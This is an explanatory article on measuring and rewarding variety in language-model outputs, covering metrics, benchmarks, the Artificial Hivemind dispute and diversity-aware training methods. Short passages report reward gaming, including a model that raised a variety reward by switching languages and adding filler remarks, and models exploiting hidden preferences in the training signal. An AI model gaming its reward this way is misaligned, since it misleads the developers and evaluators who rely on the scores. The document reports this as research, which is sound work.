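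*Beyond Precision* uses importance in this way to measure recall, and *VetScore* weights claims by risk. FACTS Multimodal uses a simpler version, in which people mark some facts as essential. An answer must cover most of these and contain no contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage test more often than GPT-5 (67.7% against 59.9%) but passed the contradiction test less often (58.8% against 64.7%). Their final scores were close, at 46.9% and 44.1%.

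These remedies shift the judgement to whoever writes the reference list. If the list is built from retrieved documents, it will leave out any warning that the search missed, and an answer that omits the warning will look complete.

### Pressure towards copying

The easiest way for an answer to stay grounded is to copy its sources. In the 2023 search engine audit, citation precision correlated at −0.96 with how useful people found the answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. The copied text matched its citation but didn't always fit the question. A correlation that strong is plausible only between the averages of the four engines, and four data points are weak evidence. But the copying explanation agrees with what Min and colleagues saw in Perplexity, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person it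 was asked about.

A claim check can also mark copied text as unsupported. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia. One was a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which Perplexity presented as fact instead of as a quotation.

The proposed remedy is to score usefulness separately. Liu and colleagues had people rate fluency and usefulness alongside the citations, and FACTS Grounding screens out answers that ignore the request. This discourages irrelevant copying, but a pasted paragraph that answers the question still passes both the screen and the grounding check. An explanation of the same facts in new words earns no more credit and is more likely to fail, because a judge may not recognise a loose paraphrase as supported.

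## How can the variety of a model's answers be measured?

An evaluator can measure variety by comparing several answers. The result depends on what counts as a difference, because two answers can differ a lot in wording but little in ideas, or vice versa. Comparing repeated answers to one prompt can reveal mode collapse, while comparing single answers to many prompts can reveal habits of style, such as a recurring sentence pattern.

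No existing measure reliably counts the ideas in open-ended text. Used together, the measures show that models often return to the same idea, but there is little good evidence on how much more varied people's answers would be.

### Counting shared words

The simplest measures look only at wording. An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words, and distinct-*n* is the share of them that are different:

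$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the set}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in the set}}$$

Researchers usually credit distinct-*n* to Li, Galley and colleagues, who wanted to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" whatever the user wrote (*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, 2015). The score tends to fall as answers get longer, because common words recur. Guo, Shang and Clavel therefore always compute it on a random sample of 40,000 *n*-grams to keep comparisons fair (*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*).

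Self-BLEU measures how much a model's answers overlap. It uses BLEU, a machine translation score based on the share of a text's *n*-grams (sequences of *n* words) that also occur in reference texts. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that the evaluator calculates BLEU for each answer, using all the others as references, and averages the scores. A high self-BLEU means that the answers repeat one another. The score depends heavily on the length of the longest sequence counted. In *Texygen* (2018), the platform for comparing text generators that introduced self-BLEU, one model scored 0.916 with sequences of up to two words and 0.408 with sequences of up to five.

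Two invented pairs of answers show what both measures miss. The first is "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief", and the second is "Time is a river" and "Hours flow past like water".

| Measure | River and thief | River and flowing water |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (higher means more varied) | 5/8 = 0.63 | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU, up to two words (lower means more varied) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Ideas | 2 | 1 |

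Each answer in the first pair shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with the other, so self-BLEU is $\sqrt{3/4 \times 2/3}$, or 0.71. The second pair scores as more varied on both measures, although its two answers express the same idea.

### Why can't scores for single answers detect collapse?

As the birthday-poem example showed, a model gets the highest average score by repeating its best-scored answer every time. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that this holds for any method that scores answers one at a time, including ratings by humans and AI judges. In their tests, one AI judge's ratings tended to rise as the generated texts became less varied.

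Generative perplexity measures how predictable a model's texts are to a second, fixed model. Developers of diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word, use it as a measure of quality. Because repetition lowers perplexity, they often also report word entropy, which is higher when a text uses many different tokens about equally often.

To show that this safeguard fails, Franca and Tong built a generator that needs no training. It lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text, in order of frequency, then repeats the list. Every text it produces is the same gibberish. The table compares it with real text and two trained models.

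| Source | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Word entropy within each text | Self-BLEU between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |
| CoBit-M, a trained model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 |
| The 400-token list | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 |

The list had the highest word entropy of anything tested on this collection and the second-best perplexity of any generator. Its entropy is high because a single text uses 400 tokens almost equally often. Word entropy measures variety within each text, so it can't show that all the texts are identical. Self-BLEU does show this, and it also shows that CoBit-M repeats itself far more than Plaid does.

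Self-BLEU misses repetition within a text. Another untrained generator drew random words for the first half of each text and copied them into the second half. Different texts had little in common, so the generator's self-BLEU was 0.053, almost the same as for real text. Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting several measures together, including position-wise entropy, which shows how much the token at each position varies from one text to the next. It is zero when all the texts are identical. But it compares exact positions, so a model could raise it by starting the same joke with a different greeting each time.

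### The effective number of ideas

If someone sorts the answers by idea, the simplest measure of variety is the number of ideas. But a plain count treats an idea that appears once in a hundred answers like one that appears fifty times. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they solve it with an effective number. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that express idea $i$, then

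$$\text{effective number of ideas} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The sum in brackets is the entropy of the shares. Two equally common ideas give an effective number of 2. If 80% of the answers express one idea and 20% express the other, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50, and the effective number is $e^{0.50}$, or 1.65.

The effective number alone can make it hard to see how dominant the most common idea is. If one idea makes up 85% of the answers and fifteen others make up 1% each, the effective number is 2.3, slightly more than for two equally common ideas. Reporting the share of the most common idea as well separates the two cases, since it is 85% in the first and 50% in the second.

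Deciding whether two answers express the same idea is a hard part of measuring variety. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story that repeats another's plot with new character names doesn't count as different.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. To score a model, they collect ten answers to a prompt and sort them into groups. The classifier compares each new answer with one random member of each existing group. If it finds a match, the answer joins that group. Otherwise, the answer starts a new group. The score, called distinct*ₖ*, is the number of groups among *k* answers.

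Across 1,100 prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Small models scored higher, with Llama 3.2 1B averaging 6.74 and Llama 3.1 405B only 3.20. All these models are now old, and bad answers count as much as good ones, which favours small models that often stray from the prompt.

The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 of the 100 remaining pairs. If it had a 21% chance of misjudging each pair, independently of the others, a model that gave one idea ten times would average about 2.1 groups, and a model that gave ten different ideas would average only about 5.4. The actual errors can't be spread that evenly, because Llama 3.2 1B scored above 5.4. Still, a model that scores near 2 may have given the same idea every time.

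### Embedding similarity and the Vendi score

Sorting answers by idea is slow, so many studies use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the mean similarity over all pairs is

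$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that this average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a model's ideas are equally common and completely unlike one another, going from two ideas to four lowers the average similarity of two random answers from 0.50 to 0.25, but going from 20 to 40 lowers it only from 0.050 to 0.025.

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number. The evaluator puts the similarity of every pair of answers into a table $K$ with $n$ rows and columns, divides it by $n$, and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. These add up to 1 and describe how the variation splits into independent directions. The score is

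$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. A similarity of 0.6 gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the score is 1.65, the same as for the 80/20 split between two ideas. If similarity is 1 between answers with the same idea and 0 between all others, the score equals the effective number of ideas.

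When similarity is computed from embeddings, however, the Vendi score doesn't count ideas. Consider two invented sets of 50 answers. In the first, 45 answers are identical, and the other five are copies of a single unrelated answer. In the second, all 50 answers rephrase one idea, and every pair has a similarity of 0.82. Mean similarity doesn't distinguish the sets, because it is 0.82 for both. The Vendi score is higher for the set with one idea (3.2) than for the set with two (1.4), because it adds up many small differences in phrasing.

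*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions of the score that give more or less weight to rare items. For the 80/20 split, the version of order 0.5 gives 1.80, while the version of infinite order, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, gives 1/0.8, or 1.25. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates. If the similarity score doesn't separate differences in phrasing from differences in ideas, none of these versions corrects that.

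### Measuring style by sentence patterns

Stylistic diversity needs its own measures, because a model can use different words in the same sentence structure every time. One way to detect this is to replace each word with its part of speech and look for repeated sequences, or templates. "A quiet village with secrets and shadows" and "a distant planet with oceans and storms" have no three-word sequence in common, so their distinct-3 is 1. But both follow the template article-adjective-noun-preposition-noun-conjunction-noun. Their distinct-3 falls to 0.5 when it is computed on parts of speech, the same score that two identical phrases would get.

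Guo and colleagues also compare whole sentences. A program turns each sentence into a tree showing which word depends on which, and they measure syntactic diversity as the average distance between trees. For vocabulary they use distinct-*n*, averaged over sequences of one, two and three words, and for meaning they use the distance between embeddings. Across their tests, diversity of vocabulary was almost unrelated to diversity of sentence structure (a correlation of 0.13) or of meaning (−0.14), while structure and meaning were correlated at 0.55. A model's score on one measure is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

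One study tested six open models of around 7 billion parameters, with one output per prompt. On stories, all six were less varied than human writers in vocabulary, structure and meaning. More than 99% of the models' sentence structures fell within the human range, but only 35–75% of the human structures fell within a given model's range. The models wrote natural sentences but left out many forms that people use. They also overused some templates, such as the one in "its feathers stained with blood" (pronoun, noun, verb, preposition, noun).

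Asking for a story that was "as creative as possible" barely changed any of the three measures. Instruction-tuned models used a richer vocabulary than their base models, but their stories varied less in meaning and especially in sentence structure. An evaluator who measured only vocabulary would conclude that tuning had made the writing more varied.

### Do the measures match human judgement?

Researchers can test a measure of variety on sets of answers they already know to be varied or repetitive. For the McDiv dataset, workers wrote five different continuations of a text to make a varied set, then paraphrased one continuation five times to make a repetitive set. A good measure should separate the two kinds of set with a single cut-off score. On one part of McDiv, embedding similarity classified 89.7% of the sets correctly.

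Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used the same dataset to test a measure without embeddings. They show a base model all the answers in turn and record how well it predicts each one. If the answers repeat an idea or a pattern, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. The measure is

$$D = C \times a_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the surprise left in the last answer after the model has seen the others, in bits per byte of text. The factor $C$ is $2^{-s}$, where $s$ is the average surprise of the answers when each is scored on its own. This factor stops random noise from counting as variety. If each answer has a surprise of 1 bit per byte on its own, $C$ is 0.5. $D$ is then 0.30 if the last answer has a surprise of 0.6 after the others, and 0.05 if it has a surprise of 0.1.

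This measure classified 84.6% of the same sets correctly, somewhat fewer than embedding similarity. It can in principle detect any pattern the base model can learn, but it can also score nonsense higher than coherent answers. With one base model, answers built from several scrambled templates scored 0.29, while coherent answers with three different ideas scored 0.19.

Even the result for embeddings may be too favourable, because McDiv's repetitive sets are paraphrases, while its varied sets usually differ in wording as well as ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the embedding-type measures did worse on a subset designed to remove differences in form. Each McDiv set also contains only five short answers. Nobody has yet tested these measures in the same way on large sets of answers to real users' open-ended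 requests.

### Counting only good answers

Random text is extremely varied but useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only answers that meet a quality bar. They call the result effective semantic diversity. For $K$ answers to one prompt, it is

$$\frac{\text{number of different answers that pass the bar}}{K}$$

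Suppose two models each write 32 programs. Eight of the first model's programs work, and each does something different, so the model scores 8/32, or 0.25. The second model writes 28 working programs that do 14 different things, so it scores 14/32, or 0.44, although half of its working programs are duplicates.

Shypula and colleagues measured variety in computer programs because a machine can check both parts of this definition. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify the form of the input but not what the program should do with it, and collected 32 programs per task. A program passes if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on every test, even if their code looks different.

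Stories have no such test, so the researchers had an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, score the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. A pair's diversity is the product of three numbers: the two quality scores and one minus the similarity score. The table shows, in standard deviations, how preference-tuned models differed from models with only supervised fine-tuning.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
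|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Difference between answers, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Variety of structure | −1.30 | not measured |

For programs, preference tuning reduced variety of form but increased the number of different working programs. That number rose only because more of the programs worked. Among working programs, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates. Preference-tuned models are therefore the better choice for getting as many usable ideas as possible from a fixed number of attempts, but the less-tuned model may do better when it is easy to generate more attempts and discard the failures.

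In the stories, however, variety of wording rose. That agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that tuned models use a richer vocabulary in a narrower range of sentences. The stories' gain in effective diversity is also less certain. The formula multiplies the difference between two stories by both of their quality scores, so quality strongly affects the result. If tuning raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.8, a pair's score rises from 0.15 to 0.26 even when the difference between the stories shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4. AI judges tend to favour polished AI prose, so part of the measured gain could reflect greater plausibility.

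Small models gave more distinct answers than larger ones on NoveltyBench, but in this study larger models had slightly higher effective diversity on both tasks. The quality bar also explains this apparent conflict, since many of the small models' extra answers probably wouldn't pass it.

Shypula and colleagues also give a version of the measure for pairs of programs, but it is flawed because it counts a pair as different whenever only one of the two programs works. A model that writes 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, while a model that writes 32 identical working programs would score 0. The simple count gives both models 1/32, or 0.03.

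### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known claim that current models give similar answers is based on embedding similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had a mean similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

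For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers from the whole collection had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Their most striking example was a request for a metaphor about time. The 1,250 answers seemed to form just two groups on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a re-analysis. They used the original answers from 43 open models, which Jiang's team had shared with them, and collected new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

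Their most important objection is that random pairs are the wrong comparison. Two random answers usually respond to different requests, so they share no topic. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than a random pair, whoever writes them. It would be fairer to compare answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

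Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs first by grouping the answers by their embeddings, and separately by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer from its text. The table compares these pairs with the original study's same-request pairs, which come from a test that used a sampling method meant to increase variety.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
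|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by AI labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by embedding groups | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs in the original study | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea. But the original pairs passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the effect remains in this fairer comparison, though it is smaller. The comparison may understate the effect, because language models also wrote the pairs with different ideas, and a shared style could make those pairs more similar than if people had written them.

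The re-analysis also rejects the two groups of time metaphors. The two-dimensional map shows only 25–41% of the variation in the new embeddings, and standard grouping methods found more than two groups in both the old and new answers. The AI labels gave a simpler picture:

| Metaphor for time | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
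| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. One idea dominated, with many rare alternatives, which is arguably a stronger case of sameness than two groups would be. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration, but they show that time was an unusually favourable example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

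The same answers show that an effective number can depend heavily on how lists are treated. Counting every metaphor in the new answers gives an effective number of 6.23. However, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors, and most of those came from five models. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was only 1.86. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether a list counts as one answer or several.

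The two teams also drew different conclusions about remedies. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the original paper called for solutions "at the model training level" after the special sampling method had failed to restore variety. They replied that the failure of one method is little evidence about others, and tested five new prompts. The most effective was an instruction to write as a poet known for startling images. It raised the effective rank of the pooled embeddings, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 43.7 to 120.2.

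The effective number of ideas rose much less than that near-tripling suggests, from 3.34 to 3.99, and the change could be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. The labelling model failed to assign an idea to about 40% of the answers to the strongest prompts, up from 20%, so some new ideas may have gone uncounted. The prompts clearly changed the wording and imagery, but the evidence that they produced more ideas is weak.

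Jiang and colleagues have since reworded their paper. The later version describes "two visually prominent regions" on the map instead of two primary clusters. It calls the random pairs a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline". It presents training as one part of a broader solution, alongside sampling methods. The similarity figures are unchanged, and Schaeffer and colleagues found nearly the same average, 0.805, in newer models.

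Neither study compares the models' answers with people's. The river has been a common image for time since ancient Greece, so human writers might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but suspected that most submissions were AI-written and discarded them.

Other studies offer partial comparisons between people and models. For 100 of NoveltyBench's prompts, eight of its authors each wrote an answer, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the 20 models. Zhang and colleagues think this underestimates human variety, because all eight worked or studied at the same institution. However, people building a test of variety may try harder than usual to be original. Guo and colleagues found human stories more varied than those of small models, but they used one story per prompt, so their comparison can't show how often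 a model repeats itself.

A decisive test would give the same requests to people and current models, verify that the people wrote their own answers, and compare how often the most common idea appeared in each group's answers.

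## What happens when variety counts towards the score?

Models trained with a reward for variety give much more varied answers than models trained to maximise quality alone, usually with little measured loss of quality. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on variety, because most of it comes from reward models and AI judges. Rewarding variety can also favour answers that are irrelevant or wrong.

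Most evaluations give developers no reason to use such a reward. Zhang and colleagues, who built NoveltyBench, looked at 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that more than 90% scored only a single answer or the best of several.

### A score that pays only for new ideas

NoveltyBench also has a utility score, which combines variety with quality. It assumes a user who reads a model's answers one at a time and asks for another with probability $p$, called patience. An answer that repeats an earlier idea earns nothing. For $k$ answers, the score is

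$$U = \frac{w_1 n_1 u_1 + w_2 n_2 u_2 + \dots + w_k n_k u_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}, \qquad w_i = p^{\,i-1}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is new and 0 if it is a repeat, $u_i$ is its quality from 1 to 10, and the weight $w_i$ is the chance that the user reads as far as answer $i$. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a set of perfect, all-different answers a score of 10. The benchmark sets $p$ to 0.8.

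With four answers, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, which add up to 2.952. The table shows three invented sets of jokes.

| Set of four jokes | Average quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| One joke of quality 9, told four times | 9 | 9 × 1 / 2.952 = 3.0 |
| Two different jokes of quality 7, then two repeats | 7 | 7 × 1.8 / 2.952 = 4.3 |
| Four different jokes of quality 7 | 7 | 7 × 2.952 / 2.952 = 7.0 |

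The repeated joke has the highest average but the lowest utility. When patience is set to zero, only the first answer counts, so the score becomes an ordinary quality score.

The benchmark uses ten answers, so a model that repeats one perfect answer scores 2.24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36 and GPT-4o scored 3.27. Llama 3.2 1B gave more distinct answers than any other model but scored only 2.81, because many of them were poor. Gemma 2 2B scored highest of the 20 models, at 4.63.

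Liu and colleagues used a score called diversity coverage to compare prompts for one answer with prompts for many. The score doesn't give later answers less weight to account for a user's limited patience. It adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the total for an ideal set of the same size. If a question has a known list of answers, such as the countries of North America, the score is the share of the list that the model named. Nobody can list every good story, so for open-ended requests the score doesn't show what share of the valid answers a model has covered.

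Diversity coverage can also reward quantity too much. For a set of 50 answers, the ideal total is 500 points. Forty distinct answers of quality 3 earn 120 points, or 24%, the same as 12 perfect ones. OLMo 2 1B, a very small model, scored highest among 18 open models on real users' prompts. Its 50 answers included an average of 42.6 distinct ones, with an average quality of 2.9. NoveltyBench's discount limits this problem, since the tenth answer counts for 13% as much as the first.

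### Learning from the rarer of the good answers

Ordinary preference training often contrasts the best-scored answer in a batch with the worst, so a nearly equal but more unusual answer gets no credit. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how to choose the pair. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a batch of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
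2. A program forms a top group and a bottom group. A setting called $\rho$ determines how much of the score range each one covers. If scores run from 2 to 10 and $\rho$ is 25%, the top group contains answers scoring at least 8 and the bottom group those scoring at most 4.
3. The program picks the rarest answer in the top group and the most common answer in the bottom group. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, uncommon words, or an AI judge's choice.
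4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns directly from pairs of answers, makes the first answer more probable relative to the second.

In one test, the researchers asked 10,000 times for the first name, city of birth and occupation of an invented person. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the number of different values as a share of validly formatted answers, averaged over the three attributes.

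| Model | Different values | Valid format | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| With DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100.0% | 0.140 |

The original model gave valid answers less than half the time, so the percentages understate the improvement. The DivPO version produced about 5,400 different values per attribute, compared with about 1,100 for the original. The quality score hardly differed between systems, so it is little help in judging whether the more unusual people were believable.

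In a second test, models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. The difference in variety was much smaller when the original Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories. Across 16 stories, DivPO's keywords led to 814 distinct words and DPO's to 708, a 15% difference, with quality scores of 0.160 and 0.164. Raising $\rho$ to 50% increased DivPO's count to 921 but reduced quality to 0.153, below the 0.161 of stories from the original model's keywords. The test measured variety by counting words, so it doesn't show how many of the plots differed.

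### Giving unusual stories more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) kept the usual pairs but changed how much each one counts. They used stories from a Reddit forum where many people respond to the same prompt, and treated the story with more upvotes as the winner of each pair. They multiplied each pair's training error by the winner's deviation, its average distance from the other stories for that prompt.

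The researchers shift and rescale the deviations so that the lowest is 0 and their sum equals the number of stories. If four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their weights could be 0, 1, 1 and 2. The most unusual story then counts twice as much as either of the middle two, and the most typical one has no effect when it wins. The distances can measure content, style or both. The weights also work with ORPO, a related training method that needs no reference model.

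Five of the researchers compared sets of four stories using summaries, without knowing which model had written each set. They judged the weighted DPO model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and said it contained the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights, because models trained on the same human stories without the weights also produced more varied stories than GPT-4o.

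Ordinary DPO on the same data is the better comparison. The judges found the weighted model more varied than DPO in 62% of cases and less varied in 26%. The weighted model had the best story in 50% of cases and DPO in 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges' agreement about variety was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means chance, so the weighted model's advantage in variety is uncertain for individual sets.

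The method needs several stories per prompt. With at most four, the automatic quality score fell, probably because training ignored too many typical but good winners. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to the level of ordinary DPO but lost some of the variety. With more stories per prompt, the weighted model's output was more varied than that of a model trained with DivPO, but usually slightly lower in quality.

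### Multiplying quality by distinctness

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that includes variety in the reward for each answer. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier identifies which ones are equivalent. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Its reward is its quality multiplied by its distinctness.

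Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug".

| Joke | Quality | Distinctness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug pun | 9 | 2/3 | 6 |
| Bug pun, reworded | 9 | 2/3 | 6 |
| Joke about passwords | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Joke about coffee | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Training makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for the batch. When the reward counts only quality, the average is 7.5, so the bug puns become more common and the other jokes rarer. When it also counts distinctness, the average is 6. The password joke then becomes more common, but the coffee joke doesn't, because its quality is too low for it to score above the average.

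This reward can only strengthen ideas that the model already produces. If all eight answers are equivalent, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a method that first trains the base model on varied creative writing, so that it produces a wider range of answers for later reinforcement learning to strengthen. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reward with an optional third factor, which measures how far an answer is from a reference set of answers.

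The table shows DARLING's results after training on 10,000 prompts from real chats. GPT-4o judged the win rates on AlpacaEval, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing.

| Llama model and training | Win rate | Creative writing (Elo) | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
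| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, quality only | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

Some of DARLING's quality gain comes from leaving out a step of the standard training method, not from rewarding variety. That step divides each reward difference by the spread of rewards in the batch, which magnifies tiny, mostly random differences between similar answers. When Li and colleagues also left it out of quality-only training, the 8B model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half the way to DARLING's 55.2%. On a separate set of creative writing prompts, it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, almost matching DARLING's 68.8%. But the quality-only model still gave only 2.28 distinct answers, so its lack of variety came mainly from the reward.

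The variety scores are also somewhat circular, because the researchers trained DARLING's classifier on the same human labels that NoveltyBench uses. Mathematics is a more independent test, since a program can check the final answers. On four competition benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING solved 26.9% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after quality-only training. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. Rewarding different solutions can therefore help even when a problem has only one correct answer.

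### Cheaper ways to add variety

Retraining a model is expensive, so other researchers have looked for variety in existing models. Liu and colleagues found that the best model for a varied set of answers differs from one prompt to the next. They trained a small program, called a router, to predict which of the 18 open models would have the highest diversity coverage for each prompt. On real users' prompts, the router's choices scored 26.3%, compared with 23.8% for the best single model. Choosing the best model for every prompt would have scored 33.0%.

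However, the router gave fewer distinct answers, 38.1 out of 50 instead of 42.6, while their average quality rose from 2.9 to 3.5. This may be a good trade, but it shows that a combined score can improve while variety falls. The router took two to three times as long as the best single model, mainly because it often picked larger models. It also didn't transfer to other prompts. When the prompt asked for one answer at a time, the router scored 14.8%, below the best single model's 18.5%.

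Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had reasoning models think in one language and answer in English. They did this by starting the model's reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". They tested four models in English and 14 other languages, with 15 answers per question.

Thinking in a language other than English raised the share of distinct answers by 5 to 8 percentage points on average. Qwen3-8B gave 5.4 distinct answers out of 15 instead of 4.3, and 6.6 when it used a different language for each answer. When models used a single language throughout, an AI judge's quality scores fell by an average of 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100. The drop can be larger for particular combinations of model and language. When DeepSeek-14B reasoned in Hebrew, its share of distinct answers rose from 38% to 50%, but its quality score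 fell from 95.8 to 89.2.

### When noise passes for novelty

A model can easily exploit a poor measure of variety. Li and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with a count of the four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. In mathematics, the model learned to raise its reward by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, lower than with no variety reward. Word-based measures also favour short answers, so *Diverse, not Short* (2025) controls for length when selecting training pairs. It reports more variety, with minor losses or gains in quality.

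Measuring ideas instead of words doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Chung and colleagues, the prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o's four stories were all about someone who doubts their fitness to lead. The weighted model's stories were about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear prince. These are more varied, but judging by the summaries, the second and third have little to do with the prompt.

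The quality score is supposed to catch such answers, but it has its own biases. The reward model that Chung and colleagues trained on upvotes scored the human stories lower than those from leading AI models. NoveltyBench also uses a reward model for its quality scores. If such a model scores polished prose higher, multiplying its score by distinctness could lead to answers with different plots but the same polished style.

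*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that some patterns stay narrow even after training designed to preserve diversity. Stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening. The paper tentatively suggests that models exploit hidden preferences in the training signal, which training then amplifies.

### When should answers stay the same?

Rewarding variety is riskier when a question has one right answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia four times and answers Canberra three times and Sydney once. Each correct answer differs from one of the other three, so its distinctness is 1/3. The wrong answer differs from all three, so its distinctness is 1. If an answer key gives 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, multiplying by distinctness gives 0.33 and 0, so the correct answers still score higher. But if a reward model gives 1 for Canberra and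 0.8 for Sydney because Sydney is plausible, the wrong answer scores 0.8 and each correct one scores 0.33.

An evaluator therefore has to decide where variety should count. NoveltyBench used GPT-4o to select prompts from real chats that suit varied answers. Its selections agreed with human labels 85% of the time on 100 prompts, so the benchmark probably still includes some requests that call for one answer.

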